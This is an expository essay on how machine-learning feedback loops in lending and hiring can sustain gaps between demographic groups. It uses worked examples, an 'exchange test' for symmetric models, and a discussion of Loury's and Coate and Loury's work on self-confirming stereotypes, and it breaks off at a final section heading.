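# Modelling how machine learning sustains gaps between groups without assuming the groups differ inherently

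## Feedback loops, groups and the modelling problem

Banks, employers and public agencies use machine learning, meaning programs that find statistical patterns in past records, to predict how people will behave and to make decisions about them. Baumann (2025), in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, lists loans, insurance, job interviews, college places and criminal risk assessments among the decisions that such predictions now inform. These decisions can change the people or the data on which later decisions depend, which researchers call a feedback loop. For example, a loan can leave a person richer or poorer when they apply for another some years later, and the record of what happened goes into the data for the next version of the program. There is now a good deal of research on how such loops affect differences between groups of people over many rounds.

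### One lending cycle

Suppose a bank has 2,000 loan applicants, half from each of two demographic groups, A and B, such as two ethnic groups. The bank sees one number for each applicant, a score, such as a credit score between 300 and 850. It uses its records of which past borrowers repaid to train a classifier, a program that sorts cases into two classes, here "will repay" and "will not".

The bank then has to pick a threshold, the score above which it approves people. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, express the most profitable choice as a break-even rule, under which the bank approves anyone whose expected cost is lower if accepted than if rejected. Suppose a default costs the bank four times what a repaid loan earns, one of two ratios that Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018) tried in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, in a lending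 example that later papers have reused. A loan with repayment probability $p$ then has an expected profit of $p - 4(1-p)$, which is zero at $p = 0.8$, so the threshold is the score at which four in five applicants would repay. At the other ratio, ten to one, the break-even probability is about 91%. If the bank uses one threshold for everybody and ignores group membership, its policy is group-blind.

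In this example, an applicant is qualified if he or she would repay. Group A has 700 qualified people out of 1,000 and group B has 400 out of 1,000, so the qualification rates are 70% and 40%. Scores are imperfect. In both groups, 80% of qualified people score above the threshold, but so do 10% of unqualified people.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants | 700 | 400 |
| Qualified and approved | 560 | 320 |
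| Unqualified and approved | 30 | 60 |
| All approved | 590 | 380 |

Is this fair? Two common requirements give different answers. Demographic parity asks for the same approval rate in every group. Writing $\hat{Y}=1$ for approval and $G$ for the group, it reads

$$\Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid G=A) = \Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid G=B),$$

and the bank fails it, with 59% against 38%. Equalized odds, which Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, introduced, makes the comparison separately among qualified people ($Y=1$) and among unqualified people ($Y=0$):

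$$\Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid G=A, Y=y) = \Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid G=B, Y=y), \quad y \in \{0,1\}.$$

The bank meets this criterion because the rates are 80% and 10% in both groups. A weaker version, equal opportunity, requires equal rates only among qualified applicants.

Hardt and colleagues objected that a bank can satisfy demographic parity by approving qualified people in one group and unqualified people in the other, as long as the percentages match. They also objected that demographic parity rules out a perfect classifier whenever qualification rates differ. In the example, a bank that made no mistakes would approve 70% of group A and 40% of group B. To approve 59% of group B, the bank would have to lend to at least 190 people who will not repay. Equalized odds always allows the perfect classifier. But both requirements apply to a single round of decisions, and neither covers the 30-point gap in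 qualification or how that gap changes afterwards.

That depends on how the loans affect borrowers. Valdrighi and colleagues note that a loan may pay for training that leads to a raise, or turn into burdensome debt. In their simulations, Liu and colleagues added 75 points to a borrower's score for repayment and subtracted 150 for a default, so a loan raises the score on average if the chance of repayment is above two thirds. The bank requires a chance of four fifths, so it turns away applicants between the two thresholds, even though a loan would raise their scores on average.

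Finally the bank retrains its classifier on its repayment records, which cover the 970 people it accepted and none of the 1,030 it rejected. Outcomes that are visible only for the people a decision-maker accepted are called selective labels. As Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) point out in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, the bank's past decisions therefore shape the data for its next ones. In the example, 84% of group B's borrowers repaid, although only 40% of the group is qualified. The bank then sets a new threshold, and the cycle repeats with the next applicants.

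Treating retraining as separate rounds is a simplification, but apparently a fair one for banks. In *AI's impact on banking*, a newsletter article from the European Central Bank's supervisors, Singh, Schupbach and colleagues (2025) found that none of 13 sampled banks let its AI models keep learning on their own after deployment. They warn against generalizing from so few banks.

### State, equilibrium and tipping point

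A modeller who wants to follow such a cycle for many rounds chooses a state, which is the set of quantities to track, and an update rule, which is an equation that computes their next values from their present ones. A toy model with a single quantity is enough to show what can happen.

Picture an isolated town. The group is now a community whose members influence one another, and the state is its qualification rate $s$. To keep things simple, let the bank's classifier be perfect, so that every qualified resident has a loan and nobody else does. Borrowers use their loans to open shops. An unqualified resident becomes qualified by finding two things in the same year, a steady job and a guarantor. Only borrowers can offer either, so the chance of finding each is $s$ and the chance of finding both is $s^2$. Meanwhile 21% of qualified residents lose their standing every year through illness, layoffs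 and the like. The update rule is

$$s_{t+1} = s_t + (1-s_t)\,s_t^2 - 0.21\,s_t.$$

If 40% of the town is qualified, each of the other 60% has a 16% chance of qualifying. That adds 9.6 percentage points while losses take away 8.4, so the rate rises to 41.2% the next year. If 20% is qualified, the chance of qualifying is only 4%. The gain is then 3.2 points and the loss 4.2, so the rate falls to 19%.

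An equilibrium is a state that the rule leaves unchanged, so here gains equal losses. One solution is $s = 0$. The others satisfy $s(1-s) = 0.21$, which gives 30% and 70%. If a small disturbance moves the town from 70% to 72%, the rate falls back to 71.4% the next year, so this equilibrium is stable. If the town moves from 30% to 31%, the rate slowly keeps rising, and if it moves to 29%, the rate slowly keeps falling. The general test is the slope of the update rule, $0.79 + 2s - 3s^2$, which is the factor by which each round multiplies a small deviation. The factor is 0.79 at 0% and 0.72 at 70%, so deviations shrink there, but it is 1.12 at 30%, so they grow. The unstable equilibrium at 30% is the tipping point. A town that starts above it moves towards 70%, and one that starts below it moves towards 0%.

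| | Start | After 10 years | After 20 years | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First town | 20% | 8% | 1% | 0% |
| Second town | 40% | 57% | 69% | 70% |
| Gap in points | 20 | 49 | 68 | 70 |

Both towns obey the same equation with the same numbers in it, and the gap between them more than triples. It is a persistent gap, one that does not vanish however long the model runs. Had the towns started at 40% and 60%, both would have ended at 70%, and a gap of the same initial size would have closed. Timing and dose matter for help as well. A one-off programme that lifts the first town from 20% to 28% wears off completely, whereas one that lifts it to 32% lasts. (An equilibrium with no qualified people at all is of course extreme. A small constant inflow of newly qualified residents would raise it above zero and leave a tipping point in place.)

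### Five kinds of feedback loop

In the toy town, the bank's decisions work through one channel, residents' actual ability to repay, but there are others. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) sorts the loops in 24 papers into five types by which part of the decision-making process the decision feeds back into.

| Loop | What the decision changes | Example |
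|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who turns up for later decisions | Non-native speakers give up on a voice assistant that keeps misunderstanding them |
| Individual | People's real characteristics | A news feed shifts its readers' political opinions |
| Feature | The characteristics that the system observes | A borrower repays a loan and the credit score goes up |
| Model | The data for training or checking the next model | An employer finds out how well people work only by hiring them |
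| Outcome | The outcome itself, before anyone observes it | A bank charges a risky borrower more interest, which makes default likelier |

The individual and feature loops are easy to confuse, and Pagan and colleagues remark that authors often describe a change in what the system observes as a change in real qualification. Someone who opens several credit lines to raise a credit score has changed only the score, so two groups' scores could converge without narrowing the gap in their ability to repay. Pagan and colleagues call a loop adversarial when it runs through this kind of strategic reaction. An adversarial individual loop can be benign, as when a student studies harder because a college has published its admission rule.

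An outcome loop closes only if someone uses the altered outcome again, for instance as training data. There is no model loop if every case enters the data regardless of the decision. Lending can contain all five loops, which is one reason researchers favour it as an example. It is also a reason to check which loops a given lending model includes.

Engineers call a feedback loop "positive" if it amplifies a change and "negative" if it dampens it. Other writers use the words for good and bad effects, so they may call a loop that traps people in poverty "negative" even though it amplifies. Pagan and colleagues prefer to ask whether the system settles down, and where. Amplification does not have to continue without limit. Growth in the second town feeds on itself but stops at 70%, because losses mount as the number of unqualified residents shrinks.

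### Assuming a gap and explaining one

The gaps these models are meant to explain are large and lasting. In *Credit Access in the United States*, Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues (2026) linked credit records to census and tax data and found average credit scores in 2020 of 719 for White, 670 for Hispanic and 621 for Black Americans, although scoring programs are not allowed to use race. The gap between Black and White people was 95 points at age 25 and 92 at age 60. Most of this gap comes from missed payments, and differences in income and wealth account for at most 10–35% of the group gaps in missed payments.

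A modeller could attribute the rest to the groups themselves by changing one line of the model. In the two-town example, the modeller could assume that the first town loses 26% of its qualified residents each year and the second loses 21%. Since $s(1-s)$ is never more than 0.25, gains in the first town can't keep up with losses at any positive $s$, and $s$ falls to zero from any start. The second town, starting at 40%, settles at 70% as before. The gap persists, but only because the modeller gave the first town a permanent disadvantage.

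Yet two identical towns reached the same end state from unequal starts, so the final gap alone can't show which account is right. The choice of intervention depends on which one is. If the first town were raised to 40%, it would climb to 70% and stay there if the towns are identical, but slide back if it has the higher loss rate.

The choice has a compact form in the notation of Creager, Madras and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Modeling for Fairness in Dynamical Systems*. They describe a person by a feature $X$, a decision $T$, a group $A$ and random influences $U$. Leaving out the subscripts on $U$, round $k$ looks like this:

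$$X^0 = f_{X^0}(A, U), \qquad T^k = f_T(X^k, A, U), \qquad X^{k+1} = f_X(X^k, T^k, A, U).$$

Group membership, $A$, can appear in three places: the starting value, the decision and the update rule. A group-blind policy removes $A$ from the decision. A symmetric model, which has the same equations and parameters for every group, also removes it from the update rule, so groups can differ only in their starting values. Creager and colleagues sketch a simple case in which a gap may still widen. One group starts with a higher average, a single threshold applies to everyone, and the feature rises for people above the threshold and falls for people below it. One would then expect the group averages to drift apart.

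Raab and Liu (2021), in *Unintended Selection*, made this restriction an explicit aim. They want models that "do not suppose inherent differences between artificial groups of people" and that "endogenize" disparities, meaning that they produce them inside the model from unequal initial conditions. An inherent difference here is one that the model takes as given and fixed, like the 26% loss rate. Their own model, in which people copy their peers within separate communities, meets this restriction because the groups differ only in size and initial qualification rate. However, a symmetric model that starts one town at 20% and another at 40% explains why the gap lasts, but not how it arose.

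## Deciding which differences between groups a model may contain

The two-town example has one short equation, so it is easy to see whether the towns differ. Published models have more parts, and any of them can contain a fixed difference between groups. A modeller who wants to explain a gap without assuming it therefore needs a list of parts to check and a test for the model as a whole.

### Where group membership can enter

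| Part of the model | Example of a difference | In a symmetric model |
|---|---|---|
| Starting qualification rate | 70% of one group would repay and 40% of the other | May differ |
| Score distribution given qualification | Qualified people in one group get lower scores | Same for all groups |
| Response to a decision | A rejection discourages one group more | Same for all groups |
| Cost of qualifying | Training costs one group more | Same for all groups |
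| Measurement noise | One group's credit files contain more errors | Same for all groups |
| Group size | One group is four times as large | May differ, with a complication explained below |
| Social ties | People mostly know their own group | Groups may be separate if the same rule governs ties in each |
| Decision rule | The groups face different thresholds | May use membership if one formula sets every threshold |

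Under the last row, a bank may use group membership provided it would treat A as it treats B if their positions were reversed. A bank that lowers the threshold for whichever group is currently behind meets this condition, but one that lowers it for group B by name does not.

Some people would set a stricter standard for social ties. The economist Glenn Loury (2003), in *Relations before Transactions*, imagines a professor who asks a class to explain lasting racial inequality without assuming innate inferiority and "without postulating any unexplained preferences for own-group associations". A model in which people copy peers inside separate communities meets the first condition, but to meet the second it would also have to explain why the communities are separate.

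Score distributions are the easiest part to misread, because two groups' scores can look different when nothing about the groups is fixed. Zhang, Tu and colleagues (2020), in *How Do Fair Decisions Fare in Long-term Qualification?*, write the scores of a group as a mixture. If $s_g$ is the qualification rate of group $g$, and $f_1^g$ and $f_0^g$ are the score distributions of its qualified and unqualified members, then

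$$\Pr(X=x \mid G=g) = s_g\, f_1^g(x) + (1-s_g)\, f_0^g(x).$$

Two groups with the same $f_1$ and $f_0$ still have different overall distributions whenever their qualification rates differ. That difference is part of the starting conditions, and only a difference in $f_1$ or $f_0$ needs further explanation.

Even then there is a choice to make. Bayes' rule gives the odds that a person with score $x$ is qualified:

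$$\frac{\Pr(Y=1 \mid x, g)}{\Pr(Y=0 \mid x, g)} = \frac{f_1^g(x)}{f_0^g(x)} \cdot \frac{s_g}{1-s_g}.$$

If the groups share $f_1$ and $f_0$ but have different qualification rates $s$, the same score means a lower chance of repayment in the group with the lower rate. That is why, in the earlier lending example, 95% of group A's borrowers repaid and only 84% of group B's. If the same score instead means the same chance of repayment in both groups while $s$ still differs, $f_1$ or $f_0$ must differ too, unless scores predict repayment perfectly.

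Liu and colleagues assume that the chance of repayment at each score is the same for both groups, while Raab and Liu assume that the score distributions for qualified and unqualified people, $f_1$ and $f_0$, are the same. Both models treat the groups identically except for their state, but they define that state differently. Liu and colleagues start from each group's whole score distribution, so any difference in $f_1$ or $f_0$ follows from the starting state. Raab and Liu track only each group's qualification rate, so everything else has to be the same for both groups.

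Scores may also fail to measure the right thing. Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (Im)possibility of Fairness*, separate the trait a decision-maker cares about from its measurement, and name two opposed assumptions. Under "what you see is what you get", measurements reflect the trait faithfully, so a gap in scores is a gap in the trait. Under "we're all equal", the groups have essentially the same distribution of the trait, so a gap in scores comes from the measurement. A symmetric model of change over time needs neither assumption. Its groups can differ in their real ability to repay today, but its equations don't require them to differ forever. Mouzannar, Ohannessian and Srebro (2018), in *From Fair Decision Making To Social Equality*, take this position when they describe their groups as equal beforehand in everything except their qualification profiles.

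### The exchange test

It is possible to check all eight rows together. Let $a$ and $b$ be the present states of groups A and B, and let $F_A(a,b)$ and $F_B(a,b)$ be their next states. A model passes the exchange test if swapping the groups' starting values swaps their futures, which for one round means

$$F_A(b,a) = F_B(a,b) \quad \text{for all } a \text{ and } b.$$

The model with two identical towns passes, because when the starting values are swapped, so that the first town starts at 40% and the second at 20%, the first now ends at 70% and the second at zero. The model with the unequal loss rates of 26% and 21% fails, because after the same swap both towns end at zero.

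When $b=a$, the condition becomes $F_A(a,a)=F_B(a,a)$, so groups that are equal in one round stay equal in every later round. A deterministic model that passes the test can therefore produce a persistent gap only if the groups start unequal.

However, the starting points may be almost equal, as with two towns just on either side of the tipping point, so the proof does not guarantee that small gaps stay small.

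In a model with random events, the swap must exchange the probabilities of the two groups' futures, though a single run can still separate groups that began exactly equal. Beliefs are part of the state, so if employers expect less of one group than of another that is otherwise identical, the swap must include those expectations, and a gap that grows out of them counts as a gap from an unequal start. Some economic models don't include time and only list the possible equilibria. For these, the test is that if the list contains an equilibrium with A at 70% and B at 30%, it must also contain the reverse.

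Unequal group sizes cause a different kind of failure. Suppose group A is 80% of applicants and group B is 20%, and the bank sets one threshold from the pooled qualification rate. If 60% of A and 40% of B are qualified, the pooled rate is 56%. By the odds formula, a bank that needs a four-in-five chance of repayment approves people whose score is at least 3.1 times as common among qualified applicants as among unqualified ones. If the starting values are swapped, the pooled rate falls to 44% and the required ratio rises to 5.1. The group that starts at 60% therefore faces a lower threshold when it is the majority than when it is the minority. Its future may differ between the two cases, so the model fails the test.

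Yet no member of either group differs from anyone else in ability or response. If group A is divided at random into four equal groups, the model has five groups, each with 20% of the applicants, and the same equations describe all of them. This five-group model passes the test. It also reproduces the original model, because the four parts of group A start equal, stay equal and together have the same weight in the pool as group A did. The difference in size therefore means only that four of five interchangeable groups happened to start in the same place.

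Raab and Liu's model has this structure, because its common threshold depends on the size-weighted average. They prove that equal groups stay equal in the model whatever their sizes, so this property is weaker than the exchange test. The argument from splitting does not cover every effect of size. A small group may supply too few records for an accurate classifier, and dividing the large group would then make its classifier worse too.

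A fairness rule can also make group size matter. A bank that identifies qualified people perfectly can reach demographic parity by turning away qualified people in the group that is ahead, or by approving unqualified people in the other group. Mouzannar and colleagues show that the more profitable option depends on each group's share of the population. If a default costs four times what a repaid loan earns, approving unqualified people is cheaper only when the group that is ahead makes up more than 80% of the population. Liu and colleagues find that parity can harm a disadvantaged group if it is small enough.

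It is therefore useful to run the test twice, first swapping only the starting values and then swapping the sizes too. If a model fails the first time and passes the second, only size distinguishes the groups.

### Six models compared

*Dynamic Modeling and Equilibria in Fair Decision Making* (Williams and Kolter, 2019) describes a group by the average of its members' chances of repaying a loan. Approved borrowers pull next year's average towards their own average, after a discount for the harm defaults do, and rejected applicants pull it towards a fixed level. The discount and the fixed level are the same for both groups.

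Zhang and colleagues give each group $g$ four probabilities, $T^g_{yd}$, that a member who is currently qualified or not ($y$) and receives decision $d$ will be qualified in the next round. Coate and Loury (1993), in *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?*, study workers who decide whether to invest in becoming qualified and employers who see only a test result. Mouzannar and colleagues describe stereotypes in that line of work as misjudgements of workers from groups that are equal beforehand.

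| Model | What may differ between groups | What is the same | Swapping starting values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Score distribution, size | Chance of repayment and effect of a loan at each score | Passes if the bank only maximizes profit; with a fairness rule, generally needs equal sizes |
| Williams and Kolter | Starting average chance of repayment | Shape of the distribution, update rule, threshold formula | Passes, but a variant with unequal estimation errors fails |
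| Zhang and colleagues | Starting rate, size, scores given qualification, responses to decisions | The bank's gain or loss from each kind of decision | Fails in general; can pass in the special case of equal scores and responses |
| Mouzannar and colleagues | Starting rate, size | Response to the selection rates in one's own group | Passes if the institution only maximizes profit; parity generally needs equal sizes |
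| Coate and Loury | Employers' beliefs | Workers, before they decide whether to invest | Passes if the swap includes beliefs |
| Raab and Liu | Starting rate, size | Scores given qualification, payoffs, classifier | Passes if sizes are equal |

Liu and colleagues model a single round, so their row covers one step. The clearest disagreement in the table is over how people respond to decisions. Mouzannar and colleagues defend the assumption that groups respond identically, arguing that demands such as demographic parity already presuppose groups that differ only in their present qualifications. Zhang and colleagues fault earlier work for assuming identical responses. In their example, college applicants have the same qualifications but different family wealth, and the richer ones can afford more preparation after a rejection.

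The example is plausible, but the four numbers are very flexible. If all four are 0.7 in one group and 0.4 in the other, the groups reach 70% and 40% in a single round and stay there, whatever the bank does and wherever they started. The final gap is therefore the one the modeller entered. Zhang and colleagues explain that each number may combine a person's willingness to make an effort, the cost of the effort and the strength of community support. These belong to three different rows of the audit list, and a reader can't tell from the number alone which of them a difference reflects.

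A reviewer for NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper, raised a similar point about scores. The reviewer wanted a justification for letting the score distribution given qualification depend on the group, but did not find this unreasonable. The published paper mentions differences in cultural background and physiology. Physiology would be an inherent difference, but whether culture would be one depends on whether the model lets it change. The same question recurs in the debate over Loury's work.

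### Loury's axiom and the taxi example

The case for keeping inherent differences out of a model draws heavily on the same economist, Loury, whose *The Anatomy of Racial Inequality* (2002) begins with three axioms about race in the United States. The first is that race is a social convention with no deeper basis in biological taxonomy. The second, which he calls anti-essentialism, is that African Americans' lasting disadvantage "is not the result of any purportedly unequal innate human capacities". He attributes it to American history, culture and political economy. The third is that slavery left a stigma that still holds African Americans back.

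Loury writes that he "simply assumed" the second axiom, and that by an axiom he means an assumption adopted for the sake of argument to see what follows. In his 2003 lecture he concedes that nobody can refute innate differences a priori and that the matter is one for scientific inquiry, though he considers the evidence for them weak. But the book also makes a stronger claim, that a democracy committed to civic equality must adopt anti-essentialism whatever the evidence. A modeller can use the axiom without accepting this claim, which is about political morality.

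In a later essay about the book, Loury imagines city taxi drivers who are reluctant to stop for young black men because they fear robbery. Suppose that young men of every race are equally likely to rob a driver. A man who only wants a ride may stop relying on taxis if he expects a long wait, while a man who intends a robbery will put up with more waiting. The drivers' caution therefore discourages honest passengers more than robbers, and robbers become a larger share of the black men who hail cabs.

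The effect can be strong. In an invented example, two groups each contain 1,000 young men, including 10 would-be robbers, and drivers stop readily only for the first group. In the second group, four in five honest men give up on taxis, but only one in five robbers does. That leaves 198 honest men and 8 robbers, so 3.9% of those who hail a cab are robbers, compared with 1% in the first group. A classifier trained on trip records would correctly find that group membership predicts robbery among people hailing cabs. If drivers had started out afraid of the first group instead, the figures would be reversed.

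Loury calls a difference endogenous if a system of interactions produces it, and exogenous if its cause lies outside the system. If the drivers conclude that young black men are more inclined to robbery, they cannot discover their mistake from their statistics, which are accurate. In Loury's credit example, black borrowers might default more often because lenders are less willing to extend their credit in a crisis, and an observer with accurate data could wrongly attribute the defaults to irresponsibility. Loury argues that this mistake matters politically because people who attribute a gap to the group itself see little reason to reform the system.

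Loury also gives an example that doesn't involve race. Boys outnumber girls both among those who do well in school mathematics and among those who end up in jail, yet only the first disparity is widely seen as a policy problem. Loury argues that most people tacitly believe boys and girls really differ in ways that lead to jail, but don't believe the same about mathematics. In his view, people judge whether something has gone wrong by combining the facts with a model of their causes, even if they have never spelled that model out.

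### Objections to symmetric models

David Gordon, in The Mises Review's *Argument by Axiom* (2002), replies that whether groups differ innately is a contingent matter, so an axiom cannot settle it. He also complains that Loury offers no data showing that self-confirming stereotypes explain anything. The linguist John McWhorter, in a published exchange about Loury's book, objects that the taxi story and others like it are "mere hypotheticals of his own fashioning".

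A symmetric model that reproduces a gap shows that such a gap can arise without inherent differences. Both critics are right that it doesn't show that such differences are absent, or that the model's mechanism produces the real gap. The result is still useful because many people infer an inherent difference from a lasting gap without noticing, and it shows that this inference is invalid. We need evidence to determine whether taxis, loans or jobs actually work this way.

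Loury himself raises the most direct difficulty for symmetry when he asks why, if the marks of race are arbitrary, black people are "so often on the short end". Any model that passes the exchange test and lets group A fall behind also lets group B fall behind, so the model alone cannot determine which group will. The explanation has to come from outside the equations, and Loury finds it in history. He argues that slavery dishonoured black people and that the resulting stigma shaped what others expected of them. The Mises Review finds this no better supported than the rest of his argument, and asks why the dishonour of slaves should affect views of their descendants many generations later. The gap in the argument is real, but its size depends on the starting conditions. A modeller can look up how much wealth or schooling each group had in a given year, but stigma is much harder to measure,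 so a model that starts from it needs more justification.

In *Race & Inequality*, the philosopher Garcia makes almost the opposite complaint, that the second axiom is uncontroversial and little follows from it. He writes that recent conservative writers on race, with the possible exception of Charles Murray, blame black disadvantage on attitudes, values and conduct, not on anything essential to black people.

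Loury's later essay contains an answer. His definition of essentialism includes beliefs about deep cultural differences, and it hardly matters for his argument whether the supposed flaw is biological or cultural. The audit supports him, because a fixed parameter for "culture" has exactly the same effect on the equations as one for ability. Garcia also notes that even Dinesh D'Souza, one of the writers he has in mind, sees black culture as a response to historical circumstances. If so, culture belongs in the state, with its own update rule, and the open question is how fast it changes when circumstances do. The axiom therefore rules out more than Garcia allows, but it doesn't rule out cultural explanations as such.

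Symmetry also has a drawback, as Zhang and colleagues' criticism shows. If one group really does live with worse schools or fewer doctors, a model that gives everyone the same parameters leaves out part of the injustice. Suppose the first of the two towns has the higher loss rate because it lacks a clinic. A modeller who overlooks this would wrongly expect a one-off increase to 40% to last.

The remedy is to attach the difference to the clinic instead of to the town. Let $E$ stand for whether a town has a clinic, and let the loss rate $\ell(E)$ be 0.21 with one and 0.26 without:

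$$s_{t+1} = s_t + (1-s_t)\,s_t^2 - \ell(E)\,s_t.$$

The model passes the exchange test again, provided that the swap moves the clinic along with the qualification rate. As long as nobody builds a clinic, the model makes the same predictions as one with a fixed group difference. But the modeller has had to say what the difference consists of, and can work out what a clinic would achieve. A clinic would save the first town from decline if it opened while the qualification rate was still above 30%, but would be too late once the rate had fallen below that. This approach requires someone to identify and measure the relevant conditions. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their response probabilities can be extremely hard to measure. A modeller who can't say what explains such a number should at least report it as an assumed difference.

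A deeper objection to the exchange test is that it treats A and B as labels that can be swapped while everything else stays fixed. In *What's Sex Got to Do with Machine Learning?*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) argue that many of the features a causal diagram shows as effects of a person's sex are part of what makes sex the social category it is, so one can't vary sex while holding those features fixed. The same reasoning applies to race. If segregated housing and unequal policing are part of what it is to be black in America, then "the same group with a different starting point" may not describe anything.

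Loury accepts part of this. He argues that marks on the body start out arbitrary but don't stay that way, and he compares them to traffic lights. Red could have meant "go", but after long use it carries a sense of prohibition that would make the colours hard to switch. A symmetric model can accommodate this by keeping the rules interchangeable and putting the accumulated meanings into the state. The exchange test also only checks equations, and it doesn't require anyone to be able to change a person's race. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's argument does restrict how one may interpret the result, though. If a model's state is a single qualification rate, one can infer little from it about what would happen to a real group in another group's position, because the model leaves out so much of that position.

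Hanna, Denton and colleagues (2020) object in *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness* that researchers treat race as a fixed attribute of individuals, when it is a product of institutions and relationships and has several dimensions. For a modeller, this is partly a practical warning about data. The taxi model needs the race that a driver perceives from a moving car. A model of people copying their peers needs data on whom they live among. The race that someone ticked on a form may be a poor guide to either.

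## Modelling expectations that shape how much people invest

In Loury's taxi example, the drivers changed who looked for a cab but not how honest anyone was. Expectations can also affect whether people acquire a skill. If employers expect little of one group, fewer of its members find training worthwhile, and the low expectation turns out to be correct, even if the groups have the same talents and training costs.

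The economist Kenneth Arrow described this possibility in 1973. A year earlier, Edmund Phelps had explained unequal treatment by assuming that employers measure minority workers' productivity less precisely. Coate and Loury (1993) credit Arrow with showing that unequal treatment can arise without assuming any such fixed difference. In Arrow's model, employers pay minority workers less for the same work. Coate and Loury kept pay equal and let employers discriminate in promotions instead, because unequal pay for one job is illegal and fairly easy to detect. They wanted to study affirmative action, which in their model can either end a stereotype or preserve it, but the stereotype can persist without any policy.

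### From belief to investment and back

A group here is a demographic category. The model has many identical employers and two jobs. Anyone can do the basic job, but only a qualified worker does the better one well. The better job is worth $w$ to every worker, qualified or not. To become qualified, a worker must invest beforehand, for instance by studying hard at school. Employers can't observe this investment and see only the worker's group and a score $x$, perhaps from a test or an interview.

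Employers start with a belief $b$, the share of the group that they think is qualified. By the same use of Bayes' rule as in the lending example, they promote a worker with score $x$ if

$$\frac{f_1(x)}{f_0(x)} \cdot \frac{b}{1-b} \ge \frac{1}{r}.$$

The left side is the odds that the worker is qualified, and $r$ is the gain from promoting a qualified worker divided by the loss from promoting an unqualified one. Higher scores are relatively more common among qualified workers, so the rule is equivalent to promoting workers whose scores reach a threshold $\theta(b)$. This threshold is lower for groups that employers think more highly of.

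Workers then decide whether to invest. Let $F_1(\theta)$ and $F_0(\theta)$ be the chances that a qualified and an unqualified worker score below the threshold. Becoming qualified raises the chance of promotion by $F_0(\theta)-F_1(\theta)$, so it is worth $w$ times that difference. A low threshold therefore does not by itself encourage workers to invest, because the incentive depends on how much qualifying improves their chance of promotion.

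Costs vary from worker to worker. If $H(c)$ is the share of workers whose cost is at most $c$, the group's qualification rate is

$$s = H\big(w\,[F_0(\theta(b)) - F_1(\theta(b))]\big).$$

The belief is self-confirming if $s=b$. Only $b$ depends on the group in these equations, so a gap is possible only if $s=b$ has more than one solution.

### Why more than one belief can be right

People gain little from investing in the skill if employers think almost nobody in their group is qualified, because employers then promote almost nobody. They also gain little if employers think almost everyone is qualified, because employers then promote nearly everyone, with or without the skill. As $b$ rises from 0 to 1, the share who invest therefore climbs from zero and later falls back to zero, and a curve of this shape can cross the line $s=b$ several times.

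For a concrete case, let scores run from 0 to 1 with densities $f_1(x)=2x$ and $f_0(x)=2(1-x)$, and set $r=w=1$. The threshold is then simply $1-b$, and the gain from investing is $2b(1-b)$. Suppose also that few workers have low costs, with $H(c)=2c^2$ up to a highest cost of about 0.71. If employers base each round's belief on the previous round's qualification rate, the update rule is

$$b_{t+1} = 8\,b_t^2\,(1-b_t)^2.$$

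The model has equilibria at 0%, about 19% and 50%. If employers initially believe that 25% of a group is qualified, the share rises to 28%, 33%, 39%, 45% and 49% over successive rounds and approaches 50%. For an identical group that starts at 15%, it falls to 13%, 10%, 7% and 3%. The slope test from the toy town is consistent with these paths. Near 19%, each round multiplies a small deviation by about 1.5, so this equilibrium is a tipping point. The other two equilibria are stable because the slope there is zero.

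Coate and Loury prove a more general result for continuous cost distributions and smoothly varying scores that never reveal for certain whether a worker has invested. Suppose that at some threshold, the share of workers who would invest is larger than the share employers must believe have invested in order to choose that threshold. Then there are at least two equilibria with some investment, besides the one with none. The condition holds if $r$ or $w$ is large enough. These equilibria may not be stable, though, and Coate and Loury doubt that an unstable one could support lasting discrimination, since small errors of perception would move the market away from it.

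### A test with three results

Their own worked example is simpler still, because employers face only one real decision. Costs are uniform between 0 and 1. Qualified workers' scores are uniform between 0.5 and 1, and unqualified workers' scores are uniform between 0 and 0.8. A score above 0.8 therefore proves that a worker is qualified, and a score below 0.5 proves that a worker is unqualified. Scores in between are unclear. A qualified worker gets an unclear score with probability $0.3/0.5 = 0.6$, and an unqualified worker gets one with probability $0.3/0.8 = 0.375$.

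Let $w=0.8$ and $r=1$, so that an employer promotes anyone who is at least as likely as not to be qualified. For a worker with an unclear score, that requires

$$0.6\,b \ge 0.375\,(1-b), \quad \text{or} \quad b \ge 0.385.$$

If employers accept workers with unclear scores, all qualified workers and 37.5% of unqualified workers get the better job. Investing is then worth $0.8 \times (1-0.375) = 0.5$, so half the group invests, and a belief of 50% is above the cutoff. If employers reject workers with unclear scores, only the 40% of qualified workers with a clear pass get the better job. Investing is then worth $0.8 \times 0.4 = 0.32$, so 32% invest, and a belief of 32% is below the cutoff. Both beliefs are self-confirming, so two identical groups of 1,000 can settle at different levels, with 500 people investing in one and 320 in the other.

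| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Employers' belief | 50% | 32% |
| Threshold | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Chance that a worker with an unclear score is qualified | 62% | 43% |
| Qualified workers | 500 | 320 |
| Promoted workers | 688 | 128 |

Both outcomes are stable, since any belief above 38.5% leads to 50% in the next round and any belief below it leads to 32%.

The gap in promotions, 56 points, is about three times the gap in qualifications. Employers pass over 192 qualified members of group B whose scores are unclear, and promote 188 unqualified members of group A with the same scores. As a result, everyone promoted from group B is qualified, compared with 73% of those promoted from group A. An employer who looked only at promoted workers' performance might conclude that group B is the stronger group. The belief that 32% of group B is qualified is still accurate, and employers can check it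 from test results alone. 12.8% of the group pass clearly, as expected if 32% are qualified and 40% of those pass clearly.

Nobody gains from employers' low belief about group B. If an employer gains one unit from promoting a qualified worker and loses one from promoting an unqualified worker, employers make 0.31 units per member of group A and 0.13 per member of group B. Every worker in B would also be better off, or at least no worse off, on the terms that group A faces.

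### Who could end the gap

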